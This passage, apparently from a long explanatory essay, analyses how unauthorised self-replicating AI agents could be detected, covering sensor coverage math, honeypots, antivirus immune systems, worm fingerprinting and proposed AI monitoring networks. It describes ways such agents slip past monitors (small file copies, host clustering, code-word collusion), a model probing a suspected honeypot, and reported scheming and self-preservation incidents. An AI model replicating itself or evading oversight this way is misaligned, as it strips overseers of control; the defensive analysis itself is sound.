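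The Symantec decoy mentioned earlier drew over 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Symantec did not say how many attackers were responsible. The agent it captured had tools for finding more exposed services and leaked keys, so it could use what it stole in one break-in to carry out the next. A replicator that depends on stolen resources has to keep looking for victims and may eventually find a decoy. Suspecting a decoy doesn't always deter an attacker. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 played the attacker, noted that a target might be a honeypot, and probed it anyway.

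### How much coverage is enough

Coverage is the share of the places a replicator could occupy that the sensors can see. Suppose the sensors see 5% of all hosts, and each copy lands on a host at random. A single copy has a 95% chance of landing out of sight. The chance that all of *n* copies do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>n</sup>

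At 5% coverage, the chance of detecting a replicator is 51% when there are 14 copies and 95% when there are 60. At 1% coverage, it takes 69 copies for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. A monitor with modest coverage will therefore detect a replicator eventually, but only after it has multiplied.

A sensor can also see a copy without recognising it. If the monitor recognises 80% of the copies it sees, effective coverage falls from 5% to 4%, and it takes 74 copies to reach a 95% chance of recognising at least one. If it recognises only 10%, which seems more realistic for a quiet agent on a rented server, effective coverage is 0.5% and it takes 598.

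The calculation for a network telescope is similar. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a telescope with 1/256 of them covers about 16.8 million. Each random probe has a one in 256 chance of landing there, so a program needs 256 probes on average to hit the telescope, which takes about 26 seconds at ten probes a second. Half of such programs would hit it within 18 seconds, and 95% within 77 seconds.

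Smaller telescopes take much longer to detect the same program. One with 256 addresses would take more than 19 days on average, and Palisade's ten addresses would take about 16 months. This helps explain why the researchers advertised their decoy instead of waiting for random visitors.

Both calculations depend on the assumption of randomness. Suppose that the 5% coverage comes from one hosting company, which has 5% of the market and watches all of its own servers. If all 60 copies go to the same host because it is cheap or familiar, the monitor sees either all of them or none. The chance of seeing any is then 5%, provided the choice of host is itself random. If the copies arrive in six groups of ten, and each group picks its host independently, the chance is 26%. The chance depends on the number of independent choices, which may be far smaller than the number of copies.

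Clustering can also help the monitor. A company with 5% of the market might attract half of all unauthorised copies because it offers free servers, and a sensor there could detect far more copies than the company's market share suggests. Designers should therefore estimate how well their sensors cover the places that replicators prefer. Nobody has good data on those preferences, because no one has yet found a population of unauthorised agents to study. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a machine learning engineer who thought agents might habitually choose certain cloud companies and kinds of domain name, and they propose collecting such habits in a shared library.

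The telescope calculation fails in a similar way. Code Red II, a 2001 worm, sent only about one probe in eight to an address chosen from the whole internet and aimed the rest at nearby addresses. At the same speed, the average wait for a distant telescope would have been about 205 seconds instead of 26. BobClaw goes directly to DigitalOcean at an address it already knows, so it has no reason to probe unused addresses. A telescope of any size has effectively zero coverage of agents like that. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has so many addresses that random probing rarely finds anything, so telescopes there are less useful even against worms.

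### Plans for watching AI agents

The essay that introduced Alice and BobClaw assigns detection to the companies that already have the relevant records. Hosting companies should plan how to find servers that call model providers frequently, and check those servers for signs of danger. Model providers should work out how to recognise requests from self-replicating agents and block them if necessary. Financial services should look for ways to notice agents among their customers, and decide when to demand stricter proof of identity. The essay recommends preparing early, because a small population of agents is much easier to remove than one that has begun to spread and adapt.

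This is a sensible division of labour, since each company can see something that the others miss. The companies can also do it by using their existing sensors in new ways. The weakness is that the search starts from "frequent calls to a model provider", which describes a large and growing share of ordinary software. Unless the companies compare records, each will have a long list of suspects and few ways to shorten it. No company appears to have announced a system built for this purpose.

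The AI Immune System plan is far more ambitious. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter would organise its network of AI monitors in four layers:

- Sensors close to each agent log its behaviour and use of resources, and make quick checks for anything unusual.
- Local guardians combine these signals and can isolate a program or restrict its resources.
- Regional hubs decide the harder cases collectively, within one to three seconds.
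- A global layer combines patterns from everywhere and updates the rules.

One planned component would trace where a piece of AI code came from and how it has changed, which most sensors do not record. The target is to go from detecting an agent to neutralising it in 15 to 30 seconds. Humans would hand over control gradually. From 2027 to 2032, the system would handle known threats by itself and leave new ones to people. After that, it would become almost fully autonomous.

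ALIGN's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* argues for such speed on the grounds that errors can spread through 50 or more connected systems in tens of seconds, while people may take ten minutes to notice. Replication has so far been slower. The Qwen agent that crossed four countries in Palisade's tests took about 54 minutes per new machine. An agent that copies only a few text files could be quicker, but it still has to rent and set up a server. Against such replicators, a monitor would lose little by taking a few minutes to alert a person, so the 15-second target is a weak reason for removing people from the decision.

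ALIGN also argues that a replicator might deceive one AI monitor but would find it exponentially harder to deceive many at once. This is true if the monitors fail independently. If each of ten monitors independently misses 20% of replicators, all ten will miss the same one about once in ten million cases. If all ten run the same model and have the same blind spot, they all miss the same 20%, so the other nine add nothing. Real networks would fall in between, probably nearer 20% if most monitors used models from the same few companies.

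A companion essay on LessWrong responds to the objection that nobody can fully monitor advanced AI. It accepts this, but points out that the human immune system is also far from perfect and nobody could live long without it. The comparison supports building some kind of monitor, but gives less support to this particular one, because a bad monitor can itself do harm. Most of the plan has not been put into practice. Its first trial, the contest to detect collusion, covers only the lowest layer. The agents discuss their collusion openly in the early rounds and use code words later.

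The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* addresses loss of control more generally, using a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. It then rates how serious the evidence is on a scale from level 0 to level 5. At level 1 the indicators appear only in research, at level 3 there are several consistent incidents in real use, and at level 5 control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

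The institute reports that all seven indicators have appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments, which puts the world above level 1 on the institute's scale. An unauthorised copy would probably count as self-preserving behaviour or as acquisition of resources. The scale helps people agree on how worried to be, but it measures only incidents that somebody has noticed, so undetected copies would not raise the level.

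*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found that governments and companies had no shared definition of loss of control. It recommends that governments agree on one with developers, along with criteria for detecting loss of control, that researchers improve the tests used for early warning, and that everyone involved share more information, including records of who is using large amounts of computing power. It also warns that ordinary security tools, such as malware detectors and sensors on individual computers, are essential but may not be enough. Tracking computing power would help to find copies that carry their own weights, but not an agent that runs on a cheap server and uses somebody else's model.

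Neither organisation has built a detector from these recommendations. The closest to a working public monitor is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Bollinger and colleagues report that the observatory examined over 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. This shows that an outside group can monitor AI behaviour without any company's permission. But the observatory relies on users to notice and post odd behaviour, so it would miss a forgotten copy that nobody is using.

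### One monitor or many

In 2002 Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver proposed a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control", modelled on the American public health agency, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, a paper on fast-spreading worms. They had calculated that a well-designed worm could infect most vulnerable computers on the internet within minutes. At the time, experts identified outbreaks mainly by discussing them on a few mailing lists, which took hours. The centre would identify outbreaks, analyse the worms quickly, help fight infections, anticipate new ways of spreading, develop detectors for them, and support research into stronger defences.

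A centre can detect patterns that no single sensor would. Suppose 60 copies of an agent run at 60 different hosting companies. Each company sees one slightly unusual server and reasonably ignores it, but an analyst with all 60 records sees a pattern. However, everybody then depends on one organisation, which can fail, fall behind or be attacked. Staniford and his co-authors were aware of this and wanted a decentralised network to gather reports from the field, using several means of communication so that a worm could not cut it off by clogging the internet.

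A fully distributed monitor has no single point of failure and can respond locally without waiting for instructions. Its members must still agree, though, even when some are faulty or controlled by an attacker. The regional hubs in ALIGN's plan would use a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, a voting method designed for this situation. Such protocols generally work only while fewer than a third of the members are faulty. This protects well against unrelated breakdowns, but a single flaw in software that all the members use could push the number of faulty members past the limit at once.

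Most recent proposals combine a small centre with many independent sensors. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that no single observer will see enough of an attack, because agents already spread their actions over several models and platforms. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where model providers, cloud companies and others would pool signals and coordinate their response. Alerts would follow a standard format so that companies could understand each other's warnings. They also want identifiers on agent traffic that reaches critical infrastructure, and more honeypots designed for agents. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international federation of monitors, independent of AI companies and of any one government, that could start with philanthropic money.

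The Hugging Face case shows roughly what a shared exchange could add. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that they were its own, as Fortune (2026) reported. The companies had been in touch privately before then, so the five-day gap does not show how long they took to share information. But other potential victims had to wait for the public announcements, and an exchange might have given them a usable warning sooner.

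Privacy is the strongest reason to limit how much data such a system centralises. The most informative sensor, the model provider's record of requests, is also the most intrusive, because those requests contain people's medical questions, legal documents and business plans. A central store of them would be an obvious target for thieves, and people with access might be tempted to misuse it. The companies could instead keep their raw records and send the centre only short alerts, and the centre could ask for more when it had legal grounds. This protects privacy much better, but the centre would miss some of the patterns it was set up to detect. In the example of 60 hosting companies, none of them would have sent an alert. One compromise is to share a few facts about many servers, such as when each started and which model provider it contacts, without any content or customer names, though even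 that would reveal a good deal about some customers.

Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome, because companies gain little by admitting problems. A supplier whose agent works inside hundreds of client businesses can see a fault that affects all of them, while each client sees only its own part. Bollinger and colleagues note that the supplier has no obligation to tell its clients. One of their interviewees thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic remedy. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider compulsory incident reports and protection for employees who disclose risks. Public health has a similar requirement, but doctors have a list of the diseases they must report. A hosting company would need a definition of unauthorised replication clear enough to apply to a server whose owner it cannot reach.

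Copies can spread to countries where a monitor's operator has no legal authority. Palisade's researchers said that a population spread over several countries, like their test copies, would be a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut it down, according to The Decoder. Even collecting evidence would be slow, since a Canadian investigator cannot simply demand a Finnish company's logs. ALIGN suggests writing international agreements into software that flags violations automatically. That could speed up detection between countries that have signed such agreements, but it does not help with a host in a country that has not. A federation has the same limit, though it may attract more members than a monitor run by one powerful government, because each country keeps control of its own sensors.

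Whoever runs the monitor also gains power over lawful users. A system that can identify every server in contact with a language model could find dissidents as easily as replicators, and a company that ran it could learn a lot about its competitors. ALIGN's plan explicitly covers catastrophic actions by humans as well as misbehaving AI, so it would have to watch people too. Under the plan, the standards for deviant behaviour would emerge partly from interaction among AI systems, with human influence but no human veto. The companion essay concedes that the comparison with biology fails here, because an immune system clearly serves its own body, but it is an open question whom an AI society's immune system would serve.

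Some of this risk comes from giving one organisation every function. A centre that can compare records but cannot shut anything down is much less dangerous, because it has to persuade a hosting company or a court before anything happens to Alice's server. This slows the response and gives a fast replicator time to make more copies. The delay seems worth accepting for now, because agents that carry their own weights still take close to an hour to copy themselves. An outside auditor should also be able to see every search the centre makes, since the people whose records it examines will usually not find out.

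## Recognising a replicator by its code or its act of copying

Antivirus software began by searching for known code. In the early 1990s, an expert would analyse each new virus, sometimes for days, and choose a signature of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes (a byte holds about one character of text). The signature had to appear in every copy of the virus but not in harmless programs. Customers typically received new signatures in monthly updates, which many never installed.

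Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, argued in 1994 that this could not last. He counted about 2,000 viruses for DOS, then the usual operating system for personal computers, with two or three more appearing each day. He extrapolated this growth to 10 million viruses by 2000, but advised readers to be very sceptical of that figure. Their scepticism would have been justified, since Christensen (1999), in *Beyond Virtual Vaccinations*, put the number at a little over 30,000 by the end of 1998. Kephart also expected networks to make viruses spread faster, and they did. In March 1999 the Melissa virus e-mailed itself around the world within days.

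### How IBM's immune system made a signature

To find viruses to analyse, IBM's software stored a checksum (a short number calculated from a file's contents) for each program and recalculated it later to see whether the program had changed. This is a poor test by itself because people often change their software. The patent *Computer immune system and method for detecting unwanted code* notes that such checkers list many modified files whenever somebody upgrades the operating system. Kephart therefore wanted the system to presume new software harmless until it found further evidence of a virus. He argued that the body can usually reject harmless foreign matter with little ill effect, but a user who deletes a legitimate program may lose days of work.

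Most viruses insert themselves into a program without destroying it, because a program that stopped working would reveal them. IBM's software kept a fingerprint of each original program, less than 100 bytes long, and used it to try to rebuild the original from the changed file. If this succeeded, the file almost certainly contained a virus, since an ordinary upgrade replaces too much of the old program to recover it. In laboratory tests, the method caught over 99% of viruses that left their host programs intact. IBM added it to its product in 1994 and had received no confirmed report of a false alarm by 1997. The method worked only on programs that the software had seen before they were infected.

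For other programs, IBM used statistical classifiers that counted short fragments of code common in viruses. The classifier for viruses that infect program files recognised about 85% of the viruses left out of its training, though IBM expected this figure to fall after adjustments to avoid false alarms. An earlier classifier examined the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads as it starts, and caught about 75% of the new boot viruses that customers encountered. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues reported in *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (1995) that this kind of detector was already in the commercial product, while the immune system was still a prototype.

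Any suspicious program went to a laboratory machine, which tried to make it replicate. The machine ran, read, copied and altered a set of decoy programs meant to be infected, and placed decoys where viruses usually look for victims. If a decoy changed, a virus was almost certainly responsible. The 1994 version used six decoys, of which a virus typically infected two or three, and had captured samples of more than 2,000 viruses in three years. Later versions used several dozen decoys and could change the date or the operating system, because some viruses copy themselves only under particular conditions. In ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999), David Chess, one of the designers, gave the example of a virus that spreads "only on alternate Wednesdays".

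Harmless files gave the laboratory more trouble than viruses did. If no decoy changed, the file might be clean or might contain a virus that needed different conditions to infect the decoys, so the machine could spend a long time testing a clean file. After a rumour that any file called EXPLORER.EXE was a virus, IBM received thousands of copies of Windows Explorer, a standard part of Windows.

Once several decoys were infected, the software compared each with its clean original to find what the virus had added, then compared the additions to find the parts they shared. It discarded data, such as stored text and numbers, because data varies more than instructions do. Any run of 16 to 24 bytes in the remaining code was a possible signature.

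### Estimating chance matches

The best signature is the one least likely to occur in harmless software. Searching a collection of harmless programs for each candidate isn't enough, because most candidates will be absent from the collection and some of those will still occur in programs outside it. IBM estimated the probability from shorter sequences, which are common enough to count. Its software tallied sequences of up to five bytes in about 20,000 ordinary programs, a gigabyte in all, and combined the tallies on the assumption that each byte depends only on the few before it. For a 16-byte candidate, the calculation is roughly

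P(b<sub>1</sub>…b<sub>16</sub>) ≈ P(b<sub>1</sub>…b<sub>4</sub>) × P(b<sub>5</sub> | b<sub>1</sub>…b<sub>4</sub>) × … × P(b<sub>16</sub> | b<sub>12</sub>…b<sub>15</sub>)

The first term is the frequency of the opening four bytes. Each of the other twelve is the probability of the next byte, given the four before it.

Suppose the opening four bytes occur once in a million positions, and each later byte follows its predecessors a quarter of the time. The estimated chance of a match at any one position is then about 6 in 100 trillion. A gigabyte has about a billion positions, so the expected number of chance matches is 0.00006, which is negligible. If an equally long candidate comes from more routine code, where each later byte follows its predecessors half the time, the expected number rises to 0.24, which makes it a bad choice.

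These estimates are poor as absolute probabilities, because patterns in real code extend over more than five bytes, but they rank candidates well, which is all that choosing a signature requires. IBM then checked the top-ranked candidate against every captured sample of the virus and against the whole collection of harmless programs. Its researchers judged that the software chose better signatures than human experts typically did. Mistakes could be expensive, and a software company had already sued at least one antivirus company for falsely identifying its product as a virus.

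Kephart and colleagues reported in 1997 that the prototype usually took less than five minutes to turn an infected sample into instructions for finding and removing the virus. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000) reported that the larger system, built with the security company Symantec, took 40 minutes to produce a cure for the Melissa virus, compared with six hours for Symantec's human analysts. The commercial product had a more cautious target. According to IT World Canada, it was designed to cure 90% of infections within 24 hours without human help.

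An epidemic could multiply the number of incoming samples by as much as a thousand. The designers therefore put gateways in front of the laboratory to compare each sample with files already analysed there. If a sample matched, the gateway could send the cure back at once. Chess said making these gateways reliable was surprisingly difficult.

### The kill signal

Kephart's 1994 design also let computers warn one another, an approach he called fighting self-replication with self-replication. A computer that found a virus would remove it and send its neighbours a "kill signal" containing the signature and any repair instructions. Each neighbour would then check itself for the virus. If infected, it would clean itself and pass the signal on. If not, it would keep the signature and send nothing. The warning would therefore follow the path of the virus and stop where the infection stopped.

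In his theoretical models, the signal was extremely effective, particularly where each computer had only a few contacts, most of them local. That pattern fits people exchanging diskettes with colleagues better than it fits a worm that picks addresses at random, because the worm's next victim is probably not a neighbour of the last.

Kephart recognised that false alarms, software faults or malicious users could also start a kill signal. The rule that only infected computers pass the signal on gives little protection against a bad signature. If the signature matches a popular harmless program, every computer with that program will wrongly detect an infection, remove the program and send the signal to its neighbours. This autoimmune response would spread like a virus. Kephart wanted to study safeguards before anyone built the signal.

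IBM built only part of it. The 1997 prototype sent each new cure to other machines on the same local network, which checked themselves immediately. Christensen reported in 1999 that the group was still trying to reproduce the distress signals that infected cells send to their neighbours.

### What became of the product

IBM first publicly demonstrated the complete system in October 1997, and a pilot with a few customers was about to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Zone* (1997). Symantec announced its own version, the Digital Immune System, in May 1999, according to ITWeb's *Symantec unveils digital immune system strategy* (1999). Bussa, in *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, dates the first commercial product to October 2000.

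By then the design had become much more centralised. Kephart's 1994 paper had ridiculed the idea of relying on one agency to cure every disease, but the product sent samples to one analysis centre and waited for its answer. The analysis was done centrally because it needed a lot of computing power and because putting a library of live viruses on every customer's computer would have been unwise. Companies also wanted an administrator to be able to inspect files before they left the building, since an infected document might be confidential. Chess pointed out that holding a sample until the administrator came in on Monday would also delay the cure.

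Antivirus companies now routinely collect suspicious files from customers and generate many of their detection rules automatically, so this part of IBM's plan has lasted. Biology's contribution is less clear. In *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, Somayaji (2007) concluded that biological metaphors had done more to describe malicious software than to help build defences against it. He had co-written *Computer Immunology* with Forrest, so he was not hostile to the approach. IBM's signature method supports his conclusion, because it relied on counting byte sequences and would work equally well without the immune analogy.

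### Code that changes with each copy

A signature works only if some part of the replicator stays the same. Polymorphic viruses change the appearance of their code each time they copy themselves, so two copies may share few bytes. IBM could handle the simplest disguises by looking for relationships between nearby bytes that the disguise left unchanged. In 1999 it still listed handling more elaborate disguises as unfinished work, according to Bussa.

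Chaumette, Ly and Tabary later made signatures more flexible. In *Automated Extraction of Polymorphic Virus Signatures using Abstract Interpretation*, they replaced the fixed string of bytes with a grammar, a set of rules describing every form the virus's code can take. They derived the grammar from the part of the virus that rewrites its code, and needed only one sample. They reported no missed copies and very few false alarms. However, the method covers only some polymorphic viruses, and a person must first gather some information about each one.

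Agent files can change without any attempt at disguise. BobClaw adds to its memory as it works, so the original and the copy soon differ. A language model can also reword the agent's instructions without changing their meaning. The parts that stay the same are mostly the OpenClaw framework and its standard instructions, and a signature taken from those would match every lawful OpenClaw installation.

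Stolen model weights are a better target, because a secret file has no lawful copies outside the company that owns it. A checksum would identify an exact copy with almost no risk of a false alarm, if somebody could inspect the disk. It would not help with open-weight models, because thousands of people have identical files for legitimate reasons, and many convert them to more compact formats, which changes the checksum.

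### Watching a program copy itself

Signatures also require somebody to have captured the replicator already. Victor Skormin, Douglas Summerville and their colleagues at Binghamton University tried to avoid this by looking for something that all self-spreading programs do. In an account published by the university, Skormin compared malicious software to diseased tissue, which shares most of its genes with healthy tissue but has a few that make it harmful. He called the corresponding part of a virus its "gene of self-replication". In 2003 the group estimated that a program can replicate itself in only about fifty ways. If so, a monitor that could detect all fifty could recognise a virus that nobody had seen before.

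To open or write to a file, a program has to ask the operating system, using a request known as a system call. A program that copies itself typically finds its own file, opens it, reads the contents, and writes them to another file that it has created or opened. Ordinary programs make each of these calls constantly, so no single call is suspicious. The monitor has to link the calls and establish that the data being written came from the program's own file. A word processor makes similar calls when someone saves a letter under a new name, but it is copying the letter, not itself.

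*Prevention of information attacks by run-time detection of self-replication in computer codes* (2007) presents a Windows tool that detects programs trying to copy themselves. It monitors a program's system calls as the program runs and suspends any replication attempt it recognises. This has two advantages over matching a signature. Disguising a virus's code doesn't hide it, because the virus still has to make the calls, and the tool can act before the copy is complete. But the tool can only detect a virus that tries to replicate while being monitored, so one that waits for a particular date stays undetected until then.

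Another research prototype used the same principle, looking for Windows programs that refer to their own files as they create or modify others. In tests, it separated file-infecting viruses from harmless programs with few or no errors. This is encouraging, but such results depend heavily on which harmless programs the researchers include, because an installer is harder to recognise as harmless than a word processor or web browser.

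### Whether lawful programs copy themselves

The Binghamton method assumes that legitimate programs very rarely replicate. This is roughly true of ordinary software, with some exceptions. Many Windows uninstallers copy themselves to a temporary folder, because a running program can't delete its own file. Some installers copy themselves to the disk so that the user can repair the program later. Updaters fetch and start a newer version of themselves, which counts as replication under a broad definition even though the code is different. Backup software copies itself along with other files.

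These exceptions are a manageable nuisance. If one program in a thousand copies itself in normal use, a company with 3,000 different programs has about three to investigate. It can put them on a list of approved programs, which will need updating only when the software changes.

AI agents are harder to detect this way. When BobClaw copies itself, the system calls come from the framework or from a file-transfer tool the framework has started. That program reads a few text files and sends them to another computer, but it doesn't read its own code. The new server downloads the framework from a public source. A monitor designed to detect programs that copy themselves would therefore detect nothing, even though a working copy of the agent now exists.

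A designer could broaden the rule to cover any process that sends an agent's instructions and memory to another machine. That would catch BobClaw, but it would also flag every owner who backs up an agent or moves it to a new laptop. A list of approved programs would not help, because OpenClaw does both the lawful and the unlawful copying, and approving it would exempt the rogue copies too. The monitor would need to check each act of copying against a record of what the owner had permitted.

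### The same thing appearing on many machines

An anomaly on a single computer is weak evidence of replication, since any program may do something odd once. In *High Order Non-Stationary Markov Models and Anomaly Propagation Analysis* (2007), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Skormin proposed waiting to see whether the anomaly spread. A worm makes nearly the same system calls on every machine it infects, so it should set off nearly the same alarm on each. A false alarm has no way to spread, so the monitor would treat an alarm as false unless it appeared on other machines in an order that matched the connections between them.

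The second condition matters because legitimate changes also spread. A software update can cause the same unfamiliar behaviour on a thousand computers in one afternoon. Those computers have usually all contacted the same update server, whereas a worm usually passes from one victim to the next. Updates that computers fetch from one another are harder to distinguish from a worm.

With this method, the monitor cannot confirm the first alarm until the replicator has reached at least one more machine. If the second machine belongs to another company that doesn't share its alarms, the monitor will dismiss the first alarm as false.

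Two systems described in 2004 looked for repetition in network traffic instead. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes one of them, EarlyBird, which the researchers ran at the University of California, San Diego. EarlyBird counted how often each 40-byte string recurred in passing traffic. If a string became common, it began counting the different computers that sent and received that string. When both counts passed a limit, typically 30, the string became a signature that the network could use to block the worm.

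Keeping count of every string would have needed too much memory, so EarlyBird tracked about one in 64. It chose them by a calculation on the string itself, so it always tracked the same ones wherever they appeared. A worm 200 bytes long contains 161 overlapping strings of 40 bytes, and the chance that EarlyBird tracks at least one is

1 − (63/64)<sup>161</sup> ≈ 92%

For a 400-byte worm the chance is above 99%. Most worms were far longer than that, so the saving in memory cost little.

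EarlyBird produced signatures for every worm known to be active on the university's network, and for several that were unknown when it found them. Its false alarms came mainly from the standard opening lines of web and e-mail traffic, from spam, and from the file-sharing system BitTorrent. EarlyBird correctly detected that spam and BitTorrent send the same content between many computers, but it was built on the mistaken assumption that only worms do this.

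*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) reduced this problem by first selecting suspicious traffic. It looked for computers that had tried and failed to connect to many addresses, as worms often do when they search for computers to infect. It then reassembled the messages from those computers, divided them into blocks and selected the most frequent blocks as signatures. On recorded traffic from real networks, it detected worms with few false alarms. In simulations, monitors that shared their lists of suspicious computers produced signatures sooner. But a signature issued very early is based on few examples of the worm, so it is more likely to match harmless traffic too.

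Polymorphic worms weaken both systems but do not defeat every signature of this kind. A worm that exploits a fault in a server may have to send certain bytes to trigger it, and researchers later combined several such short fragments into one signature. Encryption is now a bigger obstacle, because most internet traffic is encrypted and the same file looks different each time it crosses the network. BobClaw also does not search for victims, so Autograph would never select its traffic.

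A model provider can still read the requests it receives, so it can look for servers that send nearly the same text, as described earlier. It would first have to remove the standard OpenClaw instructions that all users send, and IBM's method of estimating chance matches would help it judge whether any remaining matches were coincidental. A sentence such as "be helpful and concise" appears in many agents' files, but a long note about Alice's travel plans should appear in only one. The provider could compare fingerprints of passages without employees reading them, though it would still be searching private text.

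### The size of what moves

Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its size, so a network operator can look for replicators that move a lot of data. This works much better for some replicators than for others. Sending 100 gigabytes of model weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 13 minutes.

| What the replicator copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
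|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 13.5 GB | 1 minute 48 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Agent files | 50 KB | 0.0004 seconds | 0.004 seconds |

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly has argued that an AI system copying its weights across a company's network would attract attention because it would have to send so much data to each new machine. He is probably right about most companies. If an office normally uploads 20 gigabytes a day, a single 100-gigabyte copy would be five times its usual daily total. The same copy would add only 2% to the traffic of a laboratory that backs up five terabytes every night, so the operator would also need to check where the data was going.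 Monitoring the size of transfers is most useful to a company guarding secret weights, which can limit how much data leaves its network and investigate any exception.

O'Reilly's argument does not cover an agent that copies only text files. The weights in the first row are two million times larger than BobClaw's files. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the transfer of those files, at 50 kilobytes, would also go off for nearly every e-mail attachment. Installing the framework on the new server requires a larger download, but every new OpenClaw user makes the same one.

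The copy soon sends more data than was transferred to create it. If it contacts its model provider every five minutes and includes all 50 kilobytes each time, it sends about 14 megabytes a day. That volume is still too small for an operator to notice, but the copy has to keep sending data for as long as it runs, so a monitor has far more chances to detect it than it had in the fraction of a second when the files moved.

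## Recognising departures from normal activity

Signatures find only replicators that somebody has already captured, and a monitor that looks for programs copying themselves can miss an agent like BobClaw. An anomaly detector keeps a record of normal activity and raises an alarm when current activity differs from it, so it needs neither a captured sample nor a theory of how replicators copy. It could catch a new kind of replicator, provided that the replicator does something unusual and the lawful systems around it do not.

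The best-known immune-inspired version is negative selection. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues modelled it on the way the thymus removes T cells that react to the body. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls their work the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

### The negative selection algorithm

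The algorithm starts with "self", which is data that the user knows to be clean, such as an uninfected program or a record of ordinary activity.

1. Write self as a string of symbols, usually bits, and cut it into pieces of equal length.
2. Generate a random string of that length as a candidate detector.
3. Compare the candidate with every piece of self. Discard it if it matches any of them, and otherwise keep it as a detector.
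4. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, regularly compare the protected data with the detectors. No detector matched the original data, so any match means that something has changed.

Two long strings almost never agree completely, so the algorithm needs a looser definition of a match. Forrest and her co-authors used the r-contiguous-bits rule, under which two strings match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent positions. The smaller *r* is, the more strings each detector matches.

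They illustrate the method with the string 1011011100110000, cut into 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and with *r* set to 2. The algorithm discards the candidate 1000 because it agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, and 1100 because it agrees with 0000 in the last two. The candidate 1101 doesn't agree with any piece of self in two adjacent positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 1011 to 1111, the new string agrees with the detector in the first two positions and the monitor raises an alarm.

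### What the detectors cost

For strings of length *l* in an alphabet of *m* symbols, the probability that two random strings match is approximately

P<sub>M</sub> ≈ m<sup>−r</sup> × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

For two random 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, the approximate probability of a match is 13/256, or about 0.051. Any particular run of eight bits agrees with probability 1/256. The run can begin at the first position, or at any of 24 later positions if the two strings differ in the bit just before it, which halves the chance for each of those 24. The exact probability is 0.0502, the figure Forrest and colleagues used.

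A foreign string escapes if no detector matches it. With *N* detectors, this happens with probability (1 − P<sub>M</sub>)<sup>N</sup>, so 45 detectors are enough to catch at least 90% of random foreign strings. The researchers used 46.

Producing those detectors takes the most computation. A random candidate has a 95% chance of passing the comparison with any one piece of self, but it has to pass them all. About one candidate in 13 survives when there are 50 pieces, and about one in 30,000 when there are 200. Each additional piece eliminates another 5% of the survivors, so the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the size of self, doubling with every 13 or 14 pieces.

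| Pieces of self | *r* | Detectors needed | Random candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 46 | about 600 |
| 128 | 8 | 46 | about 34,000 |
| 200 | 8 | 46 | about 1.4 million |
| 200 | 11 | 410 | about 1,260 |

In the last row, *r* rises to 11 and each detector matches far fewer strings, so many more candidates survive, but the monitor needs nine times as many detectors. Forrest and her co-authors calculated that the number of candidates is smallest when P<sub>M</sub> is roughly one divided by the number of pieces. The number of candidates therefore grows exponentially if the designer keeps the same matching rule as self gets larger. Tightening the rule avoids this growth, but the monitor then has to store and check more detectors.

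According to the 1994 paper, one advantage of the method is that the number of detectors need not grow with the size of self. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, found that this has a limit, because a set of detectors has to contain enough information to tell self from everything else. A set of 46 detectors of 32 bits holds only 1,472 bits. For random data and a 10% miss rate, they showed that a monitor needs at least one 32-bit detector for roughly every ten pieces of self. By that measure, 46 detectors can protect at most about 440 pieces.

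### Tests on real programs, and holes

In 1,000 trials with random data, 46 detectors protecting 128 pieces caught 84.3% of changes to a single piece, a little below the predicted 90.6%. Real viruses were easier to detect. The Timid virus adds about 300 bytes to a program, which alters many pieces at once and gives the detectors many chances to match. For one DOS program of 655 pieces, with *r* = 9, two detectors caught the infection in 73% of trials and ten caught it every time.

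Producing those ten detectors took an average of 7,274 candidates, whereas the formula would have predicted roughly 100 million. The formula assumes that self is random, but real programs contain repeated patterns, so a candidate that passes the comparison with one piece is more likely to pass the next. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to protect real data, and later work showed that it can also greatly underestimate that effort.

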